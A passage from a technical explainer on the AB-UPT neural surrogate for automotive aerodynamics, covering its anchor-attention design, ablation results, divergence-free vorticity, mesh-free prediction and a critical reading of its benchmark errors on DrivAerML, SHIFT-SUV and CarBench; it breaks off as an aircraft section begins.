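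The surface branch takes 16,384 points on the bodywork, and the volume branch takes the same number in the air. Each branch has its own small network for turning coordinates into tokens, because the physics differs between the two. For example, air touching the bodywork doesn't move relative to it, so there is no velocity to predict on the surface.

Both sets of tokens then pass through 12 transformer blocks, each with an attention layer and a small network that processes every token separately. In the first block, the surface and volume tokens take in information from the geometry tokens through cross-attention, so the prediction for a point behind a mirror can depend on the mirror's shape.

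The next four blocks alternate between self-attention within each branch and cross-attention between the branches. In the cross-attention blocks, each branch's tokens supply the queries, and the other branch's tokens supply the keys and values. This reflects the physics, since the pressure on a rear window depends on how the air flows over it, and the flow depends on the bodywork. The two branches share their weights in these blocks.

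In the last seven blocks, each branch has its own weights and runs independently. A final matrix multiplication turns each surface token into four numbers and each volume token into seven.

One pass of this kind gives predictions at 32,768 points. That leaves almost 150 million to go.

### Anchor attention

The 16,384 points in each branch are the anchors. They exchange information with one another through self-attention as usual. Every other point is a query point, which takes in information from the anchors but passes none on, either to the anchors or to other query points. Alkin, Bleeker and colleagues write this as

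$$\mathrm{AnchorAttention} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q(Z)\,K(A)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V(A)$$

where $Z$ contains the tokens of all $N$ points and $A$ only those of the $M$ anchors. The formula is the ordinary one for attention, except that the keys and values come from the anchors alone.

Full self-attention among 140 million points would require

$$N^2 = (1.4 \times 10^8)^2 \approx 2 \times 10^{16}$$

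comparisons in each layer. With 16,000 anchors, there are $M^2$ comparisons among the anchors and $(N-M)M$ between query points and anchors:

$$M^2 + (N - M)M = NM = 1.4 \times 10^8 \times 1.6 \times 10^4 \approx 2.2 \times 10^{12}$$

That is almost 9,000 times fewer. At a trillion comparisons per second, one layer would take more than five hours with full attention and about two seconds with anchors. Only 0.01% of the comparisons in the anchor method are among the anchors themselves. The rest involve the query points, so prediction time is proportional to the number of points the engineer asks for.

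With fixed anchors, the prediction at a point depends only on the point's position and the anchors. The network therefore defines a continuous field, which an engineer can evaluate at ten points or a hundred million without changing the value at any of them. It would be simpler to split the 140 million points into batches of 16,000 and apply self-attention to each batch separately, which also takes $NM$ comparisons, but the prediction at a point would then depend on which other points were in its batch.

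This also solves the memory problem. The program computes the anchors' keys and values once, stores them, and then processes the query points in chunks that fit on the GPU. *SMART* (Hagnberger and Niepert, 2026), a University of Stuttgart paper on a competing network, reports a test on cars with more than 20 million points each. On a GPU with 80 GB of memory, AB-UPT made predictions for every point, while Transolver, an earlier transformer for simulations in which all points influence one another, ran out of memory.

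Anchor attention predicts values at the query points more accurately than averaging the values of the nearest anchors. Alkin, Bleeker and colleagues tested this on AhmedML, a public set of 500 simulations of the Ahmed body, a simple block that stands in for a car. When they replaced anchor attention with interpolation between the three nearest anchors, the mean squared error was 2.5 times as large for surface pressure, 10 times for velocity and 14 times for vorticity. Anchor attention does better because a query point goes through all 12 blocks and takes in information from the anchors in every block after the first. In UPT, the decoder could use only the final compressed state.

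The network can be trained without query points. When trained only on anchors, its error was 0.37% higher at query points than at anchors. Including query points in training removed most of this gap and slightly improved the predictions overall, but each training step took 70% longer. The researchers used the faster, anchor-only training for most of their experiments.

### Why a small sample is enough

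A solver needs a fine mesh because it computes how quantities change from one cell to the next, and coarse cells make it inaccurate or unstable. A network doesn't calculate its answer from differences between neighbouring cells, so it can work without a fine mesh as long as it has enough anchors to represent the flow as a whole.

Alkin, Bleeker and colleagues measured how many that is by training networks with between 4,000 and 131,000 anchors on DrivAerML. Going from 4,000 to 8,000 anchors reduced the error on the test cars by 8%, while going from 32,000 to about 65,000 reduced it by only 2%. With 131,000 anchors, the network matched the training cars more closely but did worse on the test cars, a sign that it had begun to memorise the training data. An engineer can also add anchors to a trained network without retraining it. This improved the predictions, but the best results came from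 networks that were also trained with many anchors.

About 65,000 anchors were enough for simulations with 150 million cells. The standard setting is lower, at 16,384, because training compute grows with the square of the number of anchors.

Small samples also reduce the risk that the network memorizes the answers for particular sets of coordinates. DrivAerML has only 400 cars for training, and the network goes through all of them 500 times. Each pass uses a new random sample of points, so the network almost never receives the same input twice. Even over all 500 passes, it receives at most 8.2 million of a car's 140 million volume points, or less than 6%. The samples from one car share only the underlying shape and flow, which are what the network should learn. This resampling is a form of data augmentation, which is an easy substitute for more data, up to a point.

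Resampling doesn't add new car shapes, though. When the researchers trained on fewer of the 400 cars, the error on unseen cars rose. They estimate that each additional simulation costs about $2,000 in computing. Purely random sampling may also miss effects confined to very small regions. Hagnberger and Niepert list this as a limitation of their own network, which they train the same way, and it applies to AB-UPT too.

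The anchors also have to be spread over the whole car. Hagnberger and Niepert trained networks on SHIFT-SUV, a public set of simulated SUVs from the software company Luminary Cloud, and tested them only on points from the rear, as an engineer comparing spoilers might. An AB-UPT network whose anchors came from the simulation mesh had a 34% error in the air's velocity, compared with under 7% when it was tested on the whole car. Presumably all its anchors were at the rear in the rear-only test, so they received no information about the flow at the front. The error of an AB-UPT network with independently placed anchors stayed at about 6%.

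### What each part contributes

Alkin, Bleeker and colleagues built AB-UPT by changing UPT one step at a time, and they measured the effect of each change. They give the error as a relative L2 error, which is the square root of the summed squared errors divided by the square root of the summed squared true values. If the true pressures are −200 and −100 pascals and the network predicts −180 and −90, the relative L2 error is 10%. A network that predicted zero everywhere would have an error of 100%. On DrivAerML, the steps had the following effects:

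| Design step | Surface pressure error (%) | Air velocity error (%) | Vorticity error (%) | Seconds per 100 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPT | 12.67 | 16.65 | 10,424 | 7.0 |
| Larger decoder | 7.44 | 8.74 | 90.2 | 14.7 |
| Self-attention among all sampled points, no encoder | 4.35 | 6.21 | 47.9 | 14.9 |
| Anchor attention | 4.35 | 6.21 | 47.9 | 14.9 |
| Separate geometry tokens | 4.12 | 5.90 | 33.7 | 16.1 |
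| Separate surface and volume branches | 4.23 | 6.09 | 32.6 | 11.0 |
| Cross-attention between the branches | 4.24 | 5.97 | 35.8 | 11.0 |
| Separate weights in the last blocks (AB-UPT) | 3.82 | 5.93 | 35.1 | 11.0 |

The original UPT had most of its layers in the encoder and only one in the decoder. One decoder layer was too few for vorticity, which changes abruptly over short distances, and the predictions were useless. Making the decoder as large as the encoder helped a great deal. Removing the encoder and letting all the sampled points exchange information helped even more. The resulting model is a plain transformer, and it already has most of AB-UPT's accuracy.

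Anchor attention does not change the results in the table because the researchers trained and scored these networks only on anchor points, where it is identical to self-attention. It is useful because it lets the network handle millions of points beyond the anchors.

The geometry tokens reduced the vorticity error by almost a third. They helped most when the network used them in the first block. When it used them only halfway through, it did worse than a network with no geometry branch. Doubling the points that describe the shape, from 64,000 to 128,000, made no difference.

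The evidence for the branches is weaker. Separating surface and volume made training about a third faster, because each token attends to half as many others. The cross-attention that reconnects them reduced the surface pressure error on AhmedML from 3.50% to 3.35%. On DrivAerML, it barely changed the surface pressure error and slightly increased the vorticity error. The researchers report that their results vary considerably between training runs, so such small differences may be due to chance. The clearest gain came from giving each branch its own weights in the last blocks.

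Later work has changed this part of the design. In *AB-UPT for Automotive and Aerospace Applications* (2025), Alkin, Kurle and colleagues gave the branches separate weights throughout. This roughly doubled the number of weights without doubling the computation, and the results were slightly better. *Adapting Automotive Aerodynamics Surrogates to New Vehicle Families via Transfer Learning* (2026) describes a version with only one active branch, which needs no cross-attention between branches.

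A larger network can also help if there is enough data. On the 400 cars of DrivAerML, networks with more or wider layers eventually began to memorise the training data. On SHIFT-SUV, which has about 1,600 full-size cars for training, Alkin, Kurle and colleagues doubled the length of each token from 192 to 384 numbers. This reduced the average error in surface pressure by 12% but increased training time from 13.5 to 22.3 hours.

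### Vorticity that obeys an exact rule

The researchers also built a variant of AB-UPT whose vorticity predictions satisfy a mathematical rule exactly. Vorticity is the curl of the velocity, written $\boldsymbol{\omega} = \nabla \times \vec{u}$, which combines the rates at which the velocity's components change in different directions. With $\partial_j$ for the rate of change in direction $j$, the three components of the curl are

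$$\omega_1 = \partial_2 u_3 - \partial_3 u_2, \qquad \omega_2 = \partial_3 u_1 - \partial_1 u_3, \qquad \omega_3 = \partial_1 u_2 - \partial_2 u_1$$

The rule concerns the divergence of this field, which measures whether more of it leaves a small volume than enters. To calculate it, one differentiates each component in its own direction and adds up the results:

$$\nabla \cdot \boldsymbol{\omega} = \partial_1 \partial_2 u_3 - \partial_1 \partial_3 u_2 + \partial_2 \partial_3 u_1 - \partial_2 \partial_1 u_3 + \partial_3 \partial_1 u_2 - \partial_3 \partial_2 u_1$$

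For a smooth field the order of differentiation doesn't matter, so the first term cancels the fourth, the second cancels the fifth and the third cancels the sixth, and the sum is always zero. For example, the velocity field $(0, 0, x_1 x_2)$ has curl $(x_1, -x_2, 0)$, whose divergence is $1 - 1 + 0 = 0$. Because the divergence of a curl is always zero, the axis of a vortex can't begin or end in mid-air, but it can close into a loop, as in a smoke ring.

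The standard AB-UPT predicts the three components of vorticity as separate outputs, without ensuring that the vorticity's divergence is zero, as it should be. On DrivAerML, the average size of the divergence was 587 in the paper's units. Alkin, Bleeker and colleagues instead have the network predict the velocity $\hat{u}$ and calculate the vorticity as its curl, which makes the divergence zero whatever the network's weights are. The common remedy of adding a penalty for nonzero divergence to the training error only makes the divergence smaller.

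This requires derivatives of the network's output, which exist only because anchor attention defines a continuous field. The researchers approximate them by evaluating the network slightly to either side of each point:

$$\partial_j \hat{u}_i(\mathbf{x}) \approx \frac{\hat{u}_i(\mathbf{x} + \delta \mathbf{e}_j) - \hat{u}_i(\mathbf{x} - \delta \mathbf{e}_j)}{2\delta}$$

Here $\delta$ is a small distance and $\mathbf{e}_j$ is an arrow of length one in direction $j$. The terms still cancel, except for rounding error, if the divergence is calculated with the same differences. Each point needs six extra passes, two for each of the three directions. The researchers also trained this variant in two stages, first on every field except vorticity, then on all the fields together at higher numerical precision.

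The divergence fell to exactly zero, and accuracy stayed about the same. The relative L2 error of the vorticity went from 33.0% to 31.4% on DrivAerML and from 5.2% to 5.6% on AhmedML. A prediction can have zero divergence and still have an error of 31%, because the curl of any velocity field has zero divergence, even if the velocity field is wrong.

The rule also doesn't make the predicted flow satisfy the Navier–Stokes equations. For example, in the velocity field $(x_1, 0, 0)$, air speeds up in one direction and none flows in from the sides. At constant density, air would have to appear from nowhere, which violates conservation of mass. The field still satisfies the rule because its curl is zero everywhere. The variant enforces neither conservation of mass ($\nabla \cdot \vec{u} = 0$) nor the balance of forces. Emmi AI's *NeuralCFD* web page advertises the feature as "Physics-By-Construction",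 but that is true only of this one identity, and only in the variant that uses it.

### Predicting from a CAD file

A car that nobody has simulated yet normally has a CAD file but no simulation mesh. Making a mesh for even a simple AhmedML shape takes about 30 minutes, according to Hagnberger and Niepert. If a network needs a mesh, the engineer no longer gets an answer within seconds.

In its standard form, AB-UPT depends on the mesh. Its anchors are a random sample of the mesh's cells, so they are densest where the engineers expected complicated flow. Their positions give the network a lot of information about the flow in advance and focus it on those regions.

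Alkin, Bleeker and colleagues removed this dependence by training a version of the network in which the geometry branch's points and the surface anchors are spread evenly over the CAD surface, and the volume anchors evenly through the surrounding space. The solver has no results at these positions, so the anchors can't contribute to the training error. The researchers instead calculate the error at query points taken from the simulation mesh, where the correct values are known. Since query points never influence the anchors, the anchors receive no information about the mesh. Training therefore still requires the solver's meshes, which already exist for the training simulations, but predicting results for a new car doesn't require a mesh.

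| Dataset | Anchors from | Surface pressure error (%) | Air velocity error (%) | Vorticity error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AhmedML | simulation mesh | 3.01 | 1.90 | 6.52 |
| AhmedML | CAD surface and even spacing | 3.70 | 2.50 | 7.59 |
| DrivAerML | simulation mesh | 3.82 | 5.93 | 35.1 |
| DrivAerML | CAD surface and even spacing | 4.14 | 6.64 | 76.5 |

The researchers call the loss of accuracy "fairly small". That is reasonable for pressure and velocity, and so for most of what a car designer wants to know. But the vorticity error on DrivAerML more than doubled, to not far below the 100% error a network would get by predicting zero vorticity everywhere. This is probably because the simulated space is so much larger than the car that few evenly spaced anchors end up in the wake or close to the bodywork, where nearly all the vorticity is.

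As Mistral writes, AB-UPT "handles raw geometry without remeshing" on meshes of this size, but its best results come from the version that uses the mesh.

AB-UPT needs mesh-free training to predict accurately on points that don't come from a simulation mesh. Hagnberger and Niepert tested versions with and without this training on cars from SHIFT-SUV, using points from CAD surfaces and evenly spaced points in the air. The version without it had a velocity error of 141%, worse than predicting zero everywhere. The mesh-free version had an error of 7.4%, only slightly above its 6.4% on points from the simulation mesh. Alkin, Kurle and colleagues found the same on aircraft wings. Their network, trained on the solver's meshes, predicted drag and lift poorly from a plain CAD surface until they retrained it with the mesh-free method.

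Wings also show the method's limits. For the aircraft in Luminary Cloud's SHIFT-Wing dataset, the solver refines its mesh during the simulation, so the final mesh is available only once the result is. A network that doesn't need a mesh would be most useful here. In Hagnberger and Niepert's test, mesh-free AB-UPT predicted the pressure on these aircraft almost as well as the mesh-dependent version, but its error for the air around them was 40%, compared with 16% for the mesh-dependent version. Their own network SMART, which also works without a mesh, had an error of 15%. SMART has no volume anchors and derives everything from points on the aircraft's surface, so AB-UPT's larger error seems to come from its evenly spread volume anchors rather than from mesh-free prediction itself.

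### Training time, memory and speed

Training AB-UPT on DrivAerML takes about seven hours on one H100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU. The dataset is 2.7 terabytes, but training needs only 4 GB of GPU memory because each step uses a small sample of points from one car. *CarBench* (2025), an independent comparison of networks for car aerodynamics, reports a similar training time of 5 hours and 40 minutes on its own data. That time comes from AB-UPT's developers, but the *CarBench* researchers re-ran the evaluation and confirmed the accuracy. Alkin, Bleeker and colleagues estimate that Transolver++, a version of Transolver that spreads the mesh over several GPUs, would need roughly 256 GPUs to train on all of DrivAerML's points.

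Alkin, Kurle and colleagues measured prediction time on SHIFT-SUV cars, using 16,000 anchors per branch. The network took 2.1 seconds for the 3 million points on a car's surface and 31.5 seconds for the 45 million in the air around it. The total was 33.6 seconds, or about 1.4 million points per second.

The AB-UPT paper reports a time of 1.5 seconds for a complete AhmedML car, which has 22 million points, compared with 163 seconds for a plain transformer. However, the paper's evaluation procedure first reduces the number of volume points to the number of surface points, about 1 million. The 1.5 seconds therefore probably cover about 2 million points rather than all 22 million, which fits the speed measured on the SUVs.

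For a DrivAerML car, Emmi AI promises full volume fields of up to 140 million cells "in seconds on a single GPU". The paper gives no measured time for this. At the speed of the SUV test, predicting the full volume would take about 100 seconds. Predicting only the surface, which is enough to calculate drag and lift, would take about six seconds. Since the query points are independent, an engineer could also divide them among several GPUs to get the results sooner.

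Using fewer points makes prediction even faster. For the SHIFT-Wing aircraft, Alkin, Kurle and colleagues calculated drag and lift from a CAD surface with 200,000 points in 0.6 seconds, compared with 8.4 seconds for the solver's full surface of 3 million points.

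## How accurate the predictions are for cars

Three public tests measure how closely AB-UPT matches a solver on cars. Their main reported errors for surface pressure are 3.8%, 0.0064% and 13.6%. These figures look so different mainly because the researchers divided the error by different quantities. On a common scale, they would be roughly 4%, 7% and 14%.

### DrivAerML: errors in the fields

Alkin, Bleeker and colleagues used DrivAerML, the set of 500 hybrid simulations with about 140 million volume points each. They randomly chose 400 cars for training and 50 for testing. The other 50 were for validation, but 16 of those have no published results. All the cars are variants of one notchback (a saloon with a separate boot) and differ only in the same 16 parameters, so the test measures accuracy on new variants of the car used in training.

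The researchers trained AB-UPT and eight other networks five times each and reported the median run. The table lists relative L2 errors for AB-UPT and five of its competitors. LNO, OFormer and Transolver are transformers that replace full attention with a mechanism that needs less compute. The UPT in the table is the version with an enlarged decoder.

| Network | Surface pressure (%) | Wall friction (%) | Air pressure (%) | Air velocity (%) | Vorticity (%) |
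|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LNO | 20.51 | 36.44 | 27.02 | 23.27 | 173.0 |
| UPT | 7.44 | 12.93 | 10.05 | 8.74 | 90.2 |
| Transolver | 4.81 | 8.95 | 7.74 | 6.78 | 38.4 |
| OFormer | 4.48 | 8.92 | 7.10 | 6.64 | 60.4 |
| Plain transformer | 4.35 | 8.26 | 6.27 | 6.21 | 47.9 |
| AB-UPT | 3.82 | 7.29 | 6.08 | 5.93 | 35.1 |

AB-UPT has the lowest error in every column, but its lead over the plain transformer is small except for vorticity. Its error for wall friction is almost twice its error for surface pressure. The higher friction error matters less for drag, since pressure often causes 80–90% of a car's drag, according to *CarBench*.

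When developers test their own network against others, they may tune the others less carefully. Alkin, Bleeker and colleagues guarded against this by repeating Transolver's published test on the 889 coarsely meshed cars that the UPT paper also used. Their version of Transolver had a surface pressure error of 7.21%, slightly lower than the published 7.45%. They left out the newer Transolver++ because its code was not public and their reconstruction did worse than the original Transolver.

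They also compared AB-UPT with DoMINO, a network from NVIDIA, on the split that DoMINO's developers had used, in which 20% of the test cars have drag outside the range of the training cars. AB-UPT's surface pressure error was 3.76%, against a published 15.05% for DoMINO. AB-UPT did about as well here as on the random split, so the unusual cars did not noticeably raise its average error. However, because those cars are only a fifth of the test set, AB-UPT could be moderately less accurate on them without changing the average much.

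### DrivAerML: drag and lift

For drag and lift, the network predicted pressure and friction at all 8.8 million surface points of each test car, and the researchers added up the forces. They describe the accuracy as "near-perfect", based on the coefficient of determination,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (\hat{c}_i - c_i)^2}{\sum_i (c_i - \bar{c})^2}$$

where $c_i$ is the solver's drag coefficient for car $i$, $\hat{c}_i$ the network's, and $\bar{c}$ the average over the test cars. A perfect prediction gives 1, and predicting the average for every car gives 0.

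The typical error implied by a given $R^2$ depends on how much drag varies among the test cars. If their drag coefficients have a standard deviation of 20 drag counts, an $R^2$ of 0.99 means a typical error of $20 \times \sqrt{0.01} = 2$ counts, close to the solver's own statistical uncertainty of 1.5 counts. If the standard deviation is 40 counts, the same $R^2$ means an error of 4 counts. A designer choosing between two similar mirrors needs the error in counts, because the difference in drag may be only a few counts.

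### SHIFT-SUV: what an error of 0.0064% means

In October 2025, Alkin, Kurle and colleagues tested AB-UPT on SHIFT-SUV, using its 1,996 full-scale simulations. Half are of an estate version of an SUV, whose roof continues to the back of the car, and half are of a fastback version of the same SUV, whose roof slopes down to the tail. Luminary Cloud varied ten features of the shape, such as the height of the car and the angle of the windscreen, within ranges that Honda advised on. As in DrivAerML, the simulations use a hybrid method, but with about 45 million cells. The air arrives at 30 metres per second, the wheels turn and the floor moves.

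A random 80/10/10 split gave about 1,600 cars for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing. The table gives the mean absolute errors for the estates, converted to ordinary units. The errors for the fastbacks are nearly the same.

| Network | Surface pressure (Pa) | Wall friction (Pa) | Air pressure (Pa) | Air velocity (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoMINO | 42.85 | 0.213 | 682 | 1.53 |
| Transolver | 8.04 | 0.035 | 2.96 | 0.24 |
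| Plain transformer | 7.70 | 0.034 | 2.78 | 0.22 |
| AB-UPT | 7.37 | 0.032 | 2.72 | 0.21 |
| AB-UPT, larger version | 6.47 | 0.029 | 2.56 | 0.19 |

The models rank in the same order as on DrivAerML, and AB-UPT's lead over the plain transformer is again small. The larger version does better, but the researchers trained it only once, while the other figures are medians of five runs.

DoMINO's error for air pressure, 682 Pa, is too large to be a fair measure of the network. Most of the air around a car is close to atmospheric pressure, so predicting atmospheric pressure everywhere would have given a far smaller error. Something in the training set-up probably did not suit DoMINO, and the comparisons with the two transformers are more informative.

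Alkin, Kurle and colleagues also give the larger network's error in surface pressure as a percentage, 0.0064%. This is a relative L1 error, the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute true values. The report's table of absolute errors has no unit for pressure, but the two figures together reveal it:

$$\frac{6.47}{0.000064} \approx 101{,}000$$

The percentage error is tiny because the researchers divided by absolute pressure, which the car hardly changes from its atmospheric value of about 101,000 Pa. A model that predicted atmospheric pressure everywhere would also have an error well below 1%.

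The forces on a car come from differences in pressure, and a better yardstick for those is the dynamic pressure, the rise in pressure where the car brings the oncoming air to a stop:

$$q = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho v^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1.2 \times 30^2 = 540\ \text{Pa}$$

An error of 6.5 Pa is about 1.2% of this. Where the pressure is 100 Pa below atmospheric, the same error is 6.5% of the difference that matters. That is still a good result, but the 0.0064% figure makes the network look more accurate than it is.

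The relative L2 error is 0.0142%, which corresponds to about 14 Pa, more than twice the average error. The L2 calculation squares the errors, which gives large ones more weight, so a gap this large means the network is very accurate over most of the surface and much less accurate in some places.

Wall friction has no large constant background, so its relative L1 error of about 5% can be taken at face value. Its L2 error is about 6%, compared with 7.3% on DrivAerML, so the network performs similarly on the two datasets.

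How much a pressure error matters for drag depends on its pattern. Suppose that the predicted pressure is too low by 1% of $q$ over the whole rear of the car, and that the rear, seen from behind, has the same area $A_{ref}$ as the front. The drag coefficient is then too high by

$$\Delta C_d = \frac{2 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{2}\rho v^2 A_{ref}}{\rho v^2 A_{ref}} = 0.01$$

or 10 drag counts, which is a lot to an aerodynamicist. If errors of the same size are scattered, with some too high and some too low, they mostly cancel. An average field error therefore can't tell an engineer how good the drag prediction is. Alkin, Kurle and colleagues checked the forces separately and found that drag and lift agreed closely with the solver, except for the lift of some estates.

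### CarBench: a test by outside researchers

The developers of AB-UPT ran both of those tests themselves. *CarBench*, by researchers at MIT and the Toyota Research Institute, compares eleven networks on DrivAerNet++. This larger successor to DrivAerNet has 8,150 cars based on eight models. The cars include estates, fastbacks and notchbacks, with open or closed wheels and smooth or detailed underbodies. The simulations use RANS, the least compute-intensive of the main methods. The researchers used 5,819 cars for training, 1,148 for validation and 1,154 for testing. The networks predicted only the surface pressure.

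| Network | Relative L2 error (%) | Mean absolute error (m²/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| AB-UPT, trained by its developers | 13.58 | 10.81 |
| TransolverLarge | 14.57 | 12.18 |
| Transolver | 15.03 | 12.75 |
| AB-UPT, retrained for CarBench | 15.39 | 12.57 |
| Transolver++ | 15.73 | 13.65 |
| TripNet | 16.23 | 13.53 |
| PointTransformer | 19.09 | 17.05 |
| RegDGCNN | 20.06 | 17.41 |
| PointNet | 38.03 | 31.12 |

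AB-UPT is first in the official ranking and was more accurate than TransolverLarge on 88.6% of the test cars. The CarBench researchers ran this evaluation themselves, but on a network that AB-UPT's developers had already trained. When the researchers trained AB-UPT from scratch, with settings as close as possible to the documented ones, its error was higher than that of both TransolverLarge and Transolver.

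Each network was trained only once, so some of these small differences may be due to chance. AB-UPT also used just 512 anchors here, compared with 16,384 on DrivAerML. It received only coordinates, while the Transolver networks also received the direction the surface faces at each point. The results suggest that AB-UPT is among the best networks, but they don't establish that its design is better than Transolver's.

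The errors in the last column are in unusual units because the solver works with pressure divided by density. Multiplying by the air density, 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, converts AB-UPT's 10.81 to 13 Pa. The simulations use a speed of 30 metres per second, according to a table in Nerrise, Busch and colleagues (2026), *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics*. The dynamic pressure is therefore 540 Pa, the same as for SHIFT-SUV, and the error is 2.4% of that.

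So at the same speed, the 13.6% in CarBench corresponds to an average error of 13 Pa, and the 0.0064% on SHIFT-SUV to 6.5 Pa, half as much. The CarBench figures also imply that the pressure on its cars typically differs from atmospheric by about 200 Pa. If the same is true of the SUVs, AB-UPT's relative L2 error on SHIFT-SUV, calculated as in CarBench, would be about 7%. The greater variety of cars in DrivAerNet++ probably explains part of the remaining difference.

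CarBench also gives AB-UPT an $R^2$ of 0.96 for surface pressure, based on the same predictions that have an error of 13.6%. This is another reason to check which measure is used before comparing two networks.

Average errors also don't show how large the worst errors are. Half of AB-UPT's errors are below 6.2 m²/s², but 1% of points are off by more than 78 m²/s², or 17% of the dynamic pressure. Errors this large usually occur at sharp edges and strongly curved parts of the body. Leaving out the worst 0.01% of points reduced the mean squared error of one Transolver network by 16%.

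Wheels are also a difficult region, and can cause up to a quarter of a car's drag. The researchers compared the networks on a wheel only by eye, and did not test drag or lift.

CarBench's main strength is the size of its test. With 1,154 test cars, the uncertainty in the average error is at most about 0.25 percentage points. The researchers calculate that it would be about 1.2 points with 50 cars, the number in the DrivAerML test. The uncertainty in DrivAerML is probably smaller than that because its cars are more alike, but AB-UPT's lead over the plain transformer in surface pressure there was only half a point.

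### Rare and unfamiliar cars

In all the results so far, the test cars were drawn at random from the same set as the training cars. A new design may be less typical. In the SHIFT-SUV test, most of the estates have a lift below −200 newtons, but a few have much higher values, up to about +100 newtons, and Alkin, Kurle and colleagues found larger errors for these. The training set contained few such cars, and the researchers expect that adding more would help. An engineer who wants to know the lift of a new car can't tell in advance whether its value will be rare.

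Adding other types of car to the training data can make predictions better or worse. Networks trained only on estates had an average surface pressure error of 8.60 Pa on estates, and networks trained only on fastbacks had an error of 8.38 Pa on fastbacks. Training on both types, with the same number of training steps, reduced these errors to 7.73 and 7.70 Pa. Adding simulations of fastbacks thus improves predictions for estates, and vice versa. The combined set has twice as many cars, though, so this comparison can't separate the benefit of variety from that of more data. The networks received no label for the type of car, since the shape already reveals it.

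Mixing sizes had the opposite effect. SHIFT-SUV also has about 2,000 simulations at quarter scale, the size of a wind-tunnel model. When the researchers trained one network on both sizes, training became unstable, even though they gave the network the scale as an input. Training on each size separately was stable. They suspect that the two sizes require conflicting changes to the weights, so a step that reduces the error for a large car increases it for a small one.

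Speed may contribute to this. Nerrise and colleagues list a speed of 50 metres per second for a published sample of the quarter-scale runs. Pressure differences grow with the square of the speed, so they would be about 2.8 times as large on the small cars as on full-size cars of the same shape.

*CarBench* tested Transolver and Transolver++ on body types that were missing from their training data. It did not test AB-UPT this way. The table shows Transolver's errors, and those of Transolver++ are similar. When the training set included all three body types, Transolver's error was 15.0%.

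| Body types in training | Cars in training | Body types in the test | Relative L2 error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estates and fastbacks | 5,374 | Notchbacks | 17.3 |
| Fastbacks and notchbacks | 5,388 | Estates | 23.9 |
| Fastbacks | 4,265 | Estates and notchbacks | 25.4 |
| Estates | 1,108 | Fastbacks and notchbacks | 39.8 |
| Notchbacks | 1,122 | Estates and fastbacks | 43.0 |
| Estates and notchbacks | 2,231 | Fastbacks | 48.9 |

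The loss of accuracy is small for notchbacks, but the error more than triples for fastbacks, and a prediction that is off by half is of little use to a designer. Most cars in DrivAerNet++ are fastbacks, so leaving them out also makes the training set much smaller. The researchers point out that their test can't separate the effect of the missing shapes from that of the smaller training set.

Nerrise and colleagues, at Siemens and Stanford, set a harder task in November 2026. They trained five networks, including Transolver, DoMINO and GINO but not AB-UPT, on DrivAerML and tested them on other datasets without further training. Transolver's pressure error was 0.042 on DrivAerML, 0.73 on quarter-scale SHIFT-SUV cars and 1.02 on DrivAerNet++. These appear to be relative L2 errors, since 0.042 is close to the 4.81% that Alkin, Bleeker and colleagues measured. On that scale, predicting zero everywhere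 gives an error of 1, so Transolver's predictions were of little use on the new data. The datasets differ in solver, turbulence model, speed, size and car shape, all of which may have contributed to the errors.

Fine-tuning on ten simulations from SHIFT-SUV reduced Transolver's error from 0.73 to 0.097. But a Transolver network trained from scratch on the same ten, starting with random weights, reached 0.103, so the earlier training on DrivAerML barely helped. Across all networks and datasets, fine-tuning beat training from scratch in fewer than half of the comparisons. The GP-UPT experiment had much more encouraging results, but both of its datasets consisted of variants of the DrivAer car.

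Fine-tuning also made the networks worse at their original task. After GINO was fine-tuned on ten DrivAerNet++ cars, its error on DrivAerML rose from 0.27 to 0.56. Nerrise and colleagues largely prevented this by continuing to train on the DrivAerML cars most similar to the new ones, and skipping any training step on those cars that conflicted with the new data. This reduced the error on the original cars in 77 of 80 settings and kept accuracy on the new ones about the same.

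A carmaker that moves from saloons to SUVs will therefore probably need to run new simulations before relying on the network, though perhaps not many.

### Matching a solver and matching a wind tunnel

In all of these tests, the "true" values come from a solver. The difference between a predicted drag coefficient and the real one has two parts:

$$\hat{c} - c_{real} = (\hat{c} - c_{solver}) + (c_{solver} - c_{real})$$

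The tests measure only how closely the network matches the simulations. The simulations also differ from wind-tunnel measurements, and the network learns that error from its training data. For DrivAerNet++, *CarBench* reports that the basic simulations deviate from the measurements by less than 3% for the fastback and less than 5% for the estate and notchback. If these figures refer to drag, 5% of a coefficient of 0.300 is 15 counts. A network that matches such a solver to within 3 counts could then be up to 18 counts away from the measurement, and one that matches it exactly could still be up to 15 counts away.

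The solver's error matters less when an engineer only wants to know which of two designs is better. If the solver overestimates the drag of both by 15 counts, the difference between them is still right. But the difference can be wrong when the error depends on the shape. RANS is unreliable where the air separates from the body, and the shape of the rear determines where that happens. RANS could therefore rank the worse of two rear designs as better, and a network trained on its results would reproduce the error.

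Hybrid simulations should be better in this respect, and agreement with them is more meaningful than agreement with RANS, but the evidence connecting them to measurements is limited. Ashton, Fliessbach and colleagues compared two of their shapes with a wind tunnel and found small differences even where the overall agreement was good. The measurements indicate a small region of recirculating air where the rear window meets the boot, which the simulation reproduced less clearly along the centre of the car. For SHIFT-SUV, the wind-tunnel comparison used the quarter-scale model, but AB-UPT was trained on the full-scale simulations, for which Luminary Cloud adjusted the set-up.

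None of the three tests compares a network's prediction directly with a measurement. That would require building several cars that were not in the training set and testing them in a wind tunnel. Comparing the measurements with the predictions of both the network and the solver would show how much error each adds.

A wind tunnel also differs from a road, and a simulation can leave out things that affect a real car. In DrivAerML, for example, the cooling inlets are closed and the wheels stand still, so a network trained on it can't predict the effects of open inlets or turning wheels, however closely it matches the solver.

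## How the models predict airflow over aircraft wings

Cars travel much slower than sound, and in the car tests the air always came from straight ahead. An airliner cruises at about 85% of the speed of sound, and its speed and angle to the air change during a flight. Mistral lists two papers with aircraft results among the work behind Physics AI. One tests AB-UPT on SHIFT-Wing, a set of simulated airliners, and the other tests it on about 30,000 isolated wings.

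### Compressible air and shock waves

The Mach number is the speed of the flow divided by the speed of sound, $M = U/a$. In the cold air at 35,000 feet, sound travels at about 297 metres per second, so Mach 0.85 is roughly 900 km/h.

When air comes to a stop against the nose of a vehicle, its density rises by the factor

$$\frac{\rho_0}{\rho} = (1 + 0.2\,M^2)^{2.5}$$

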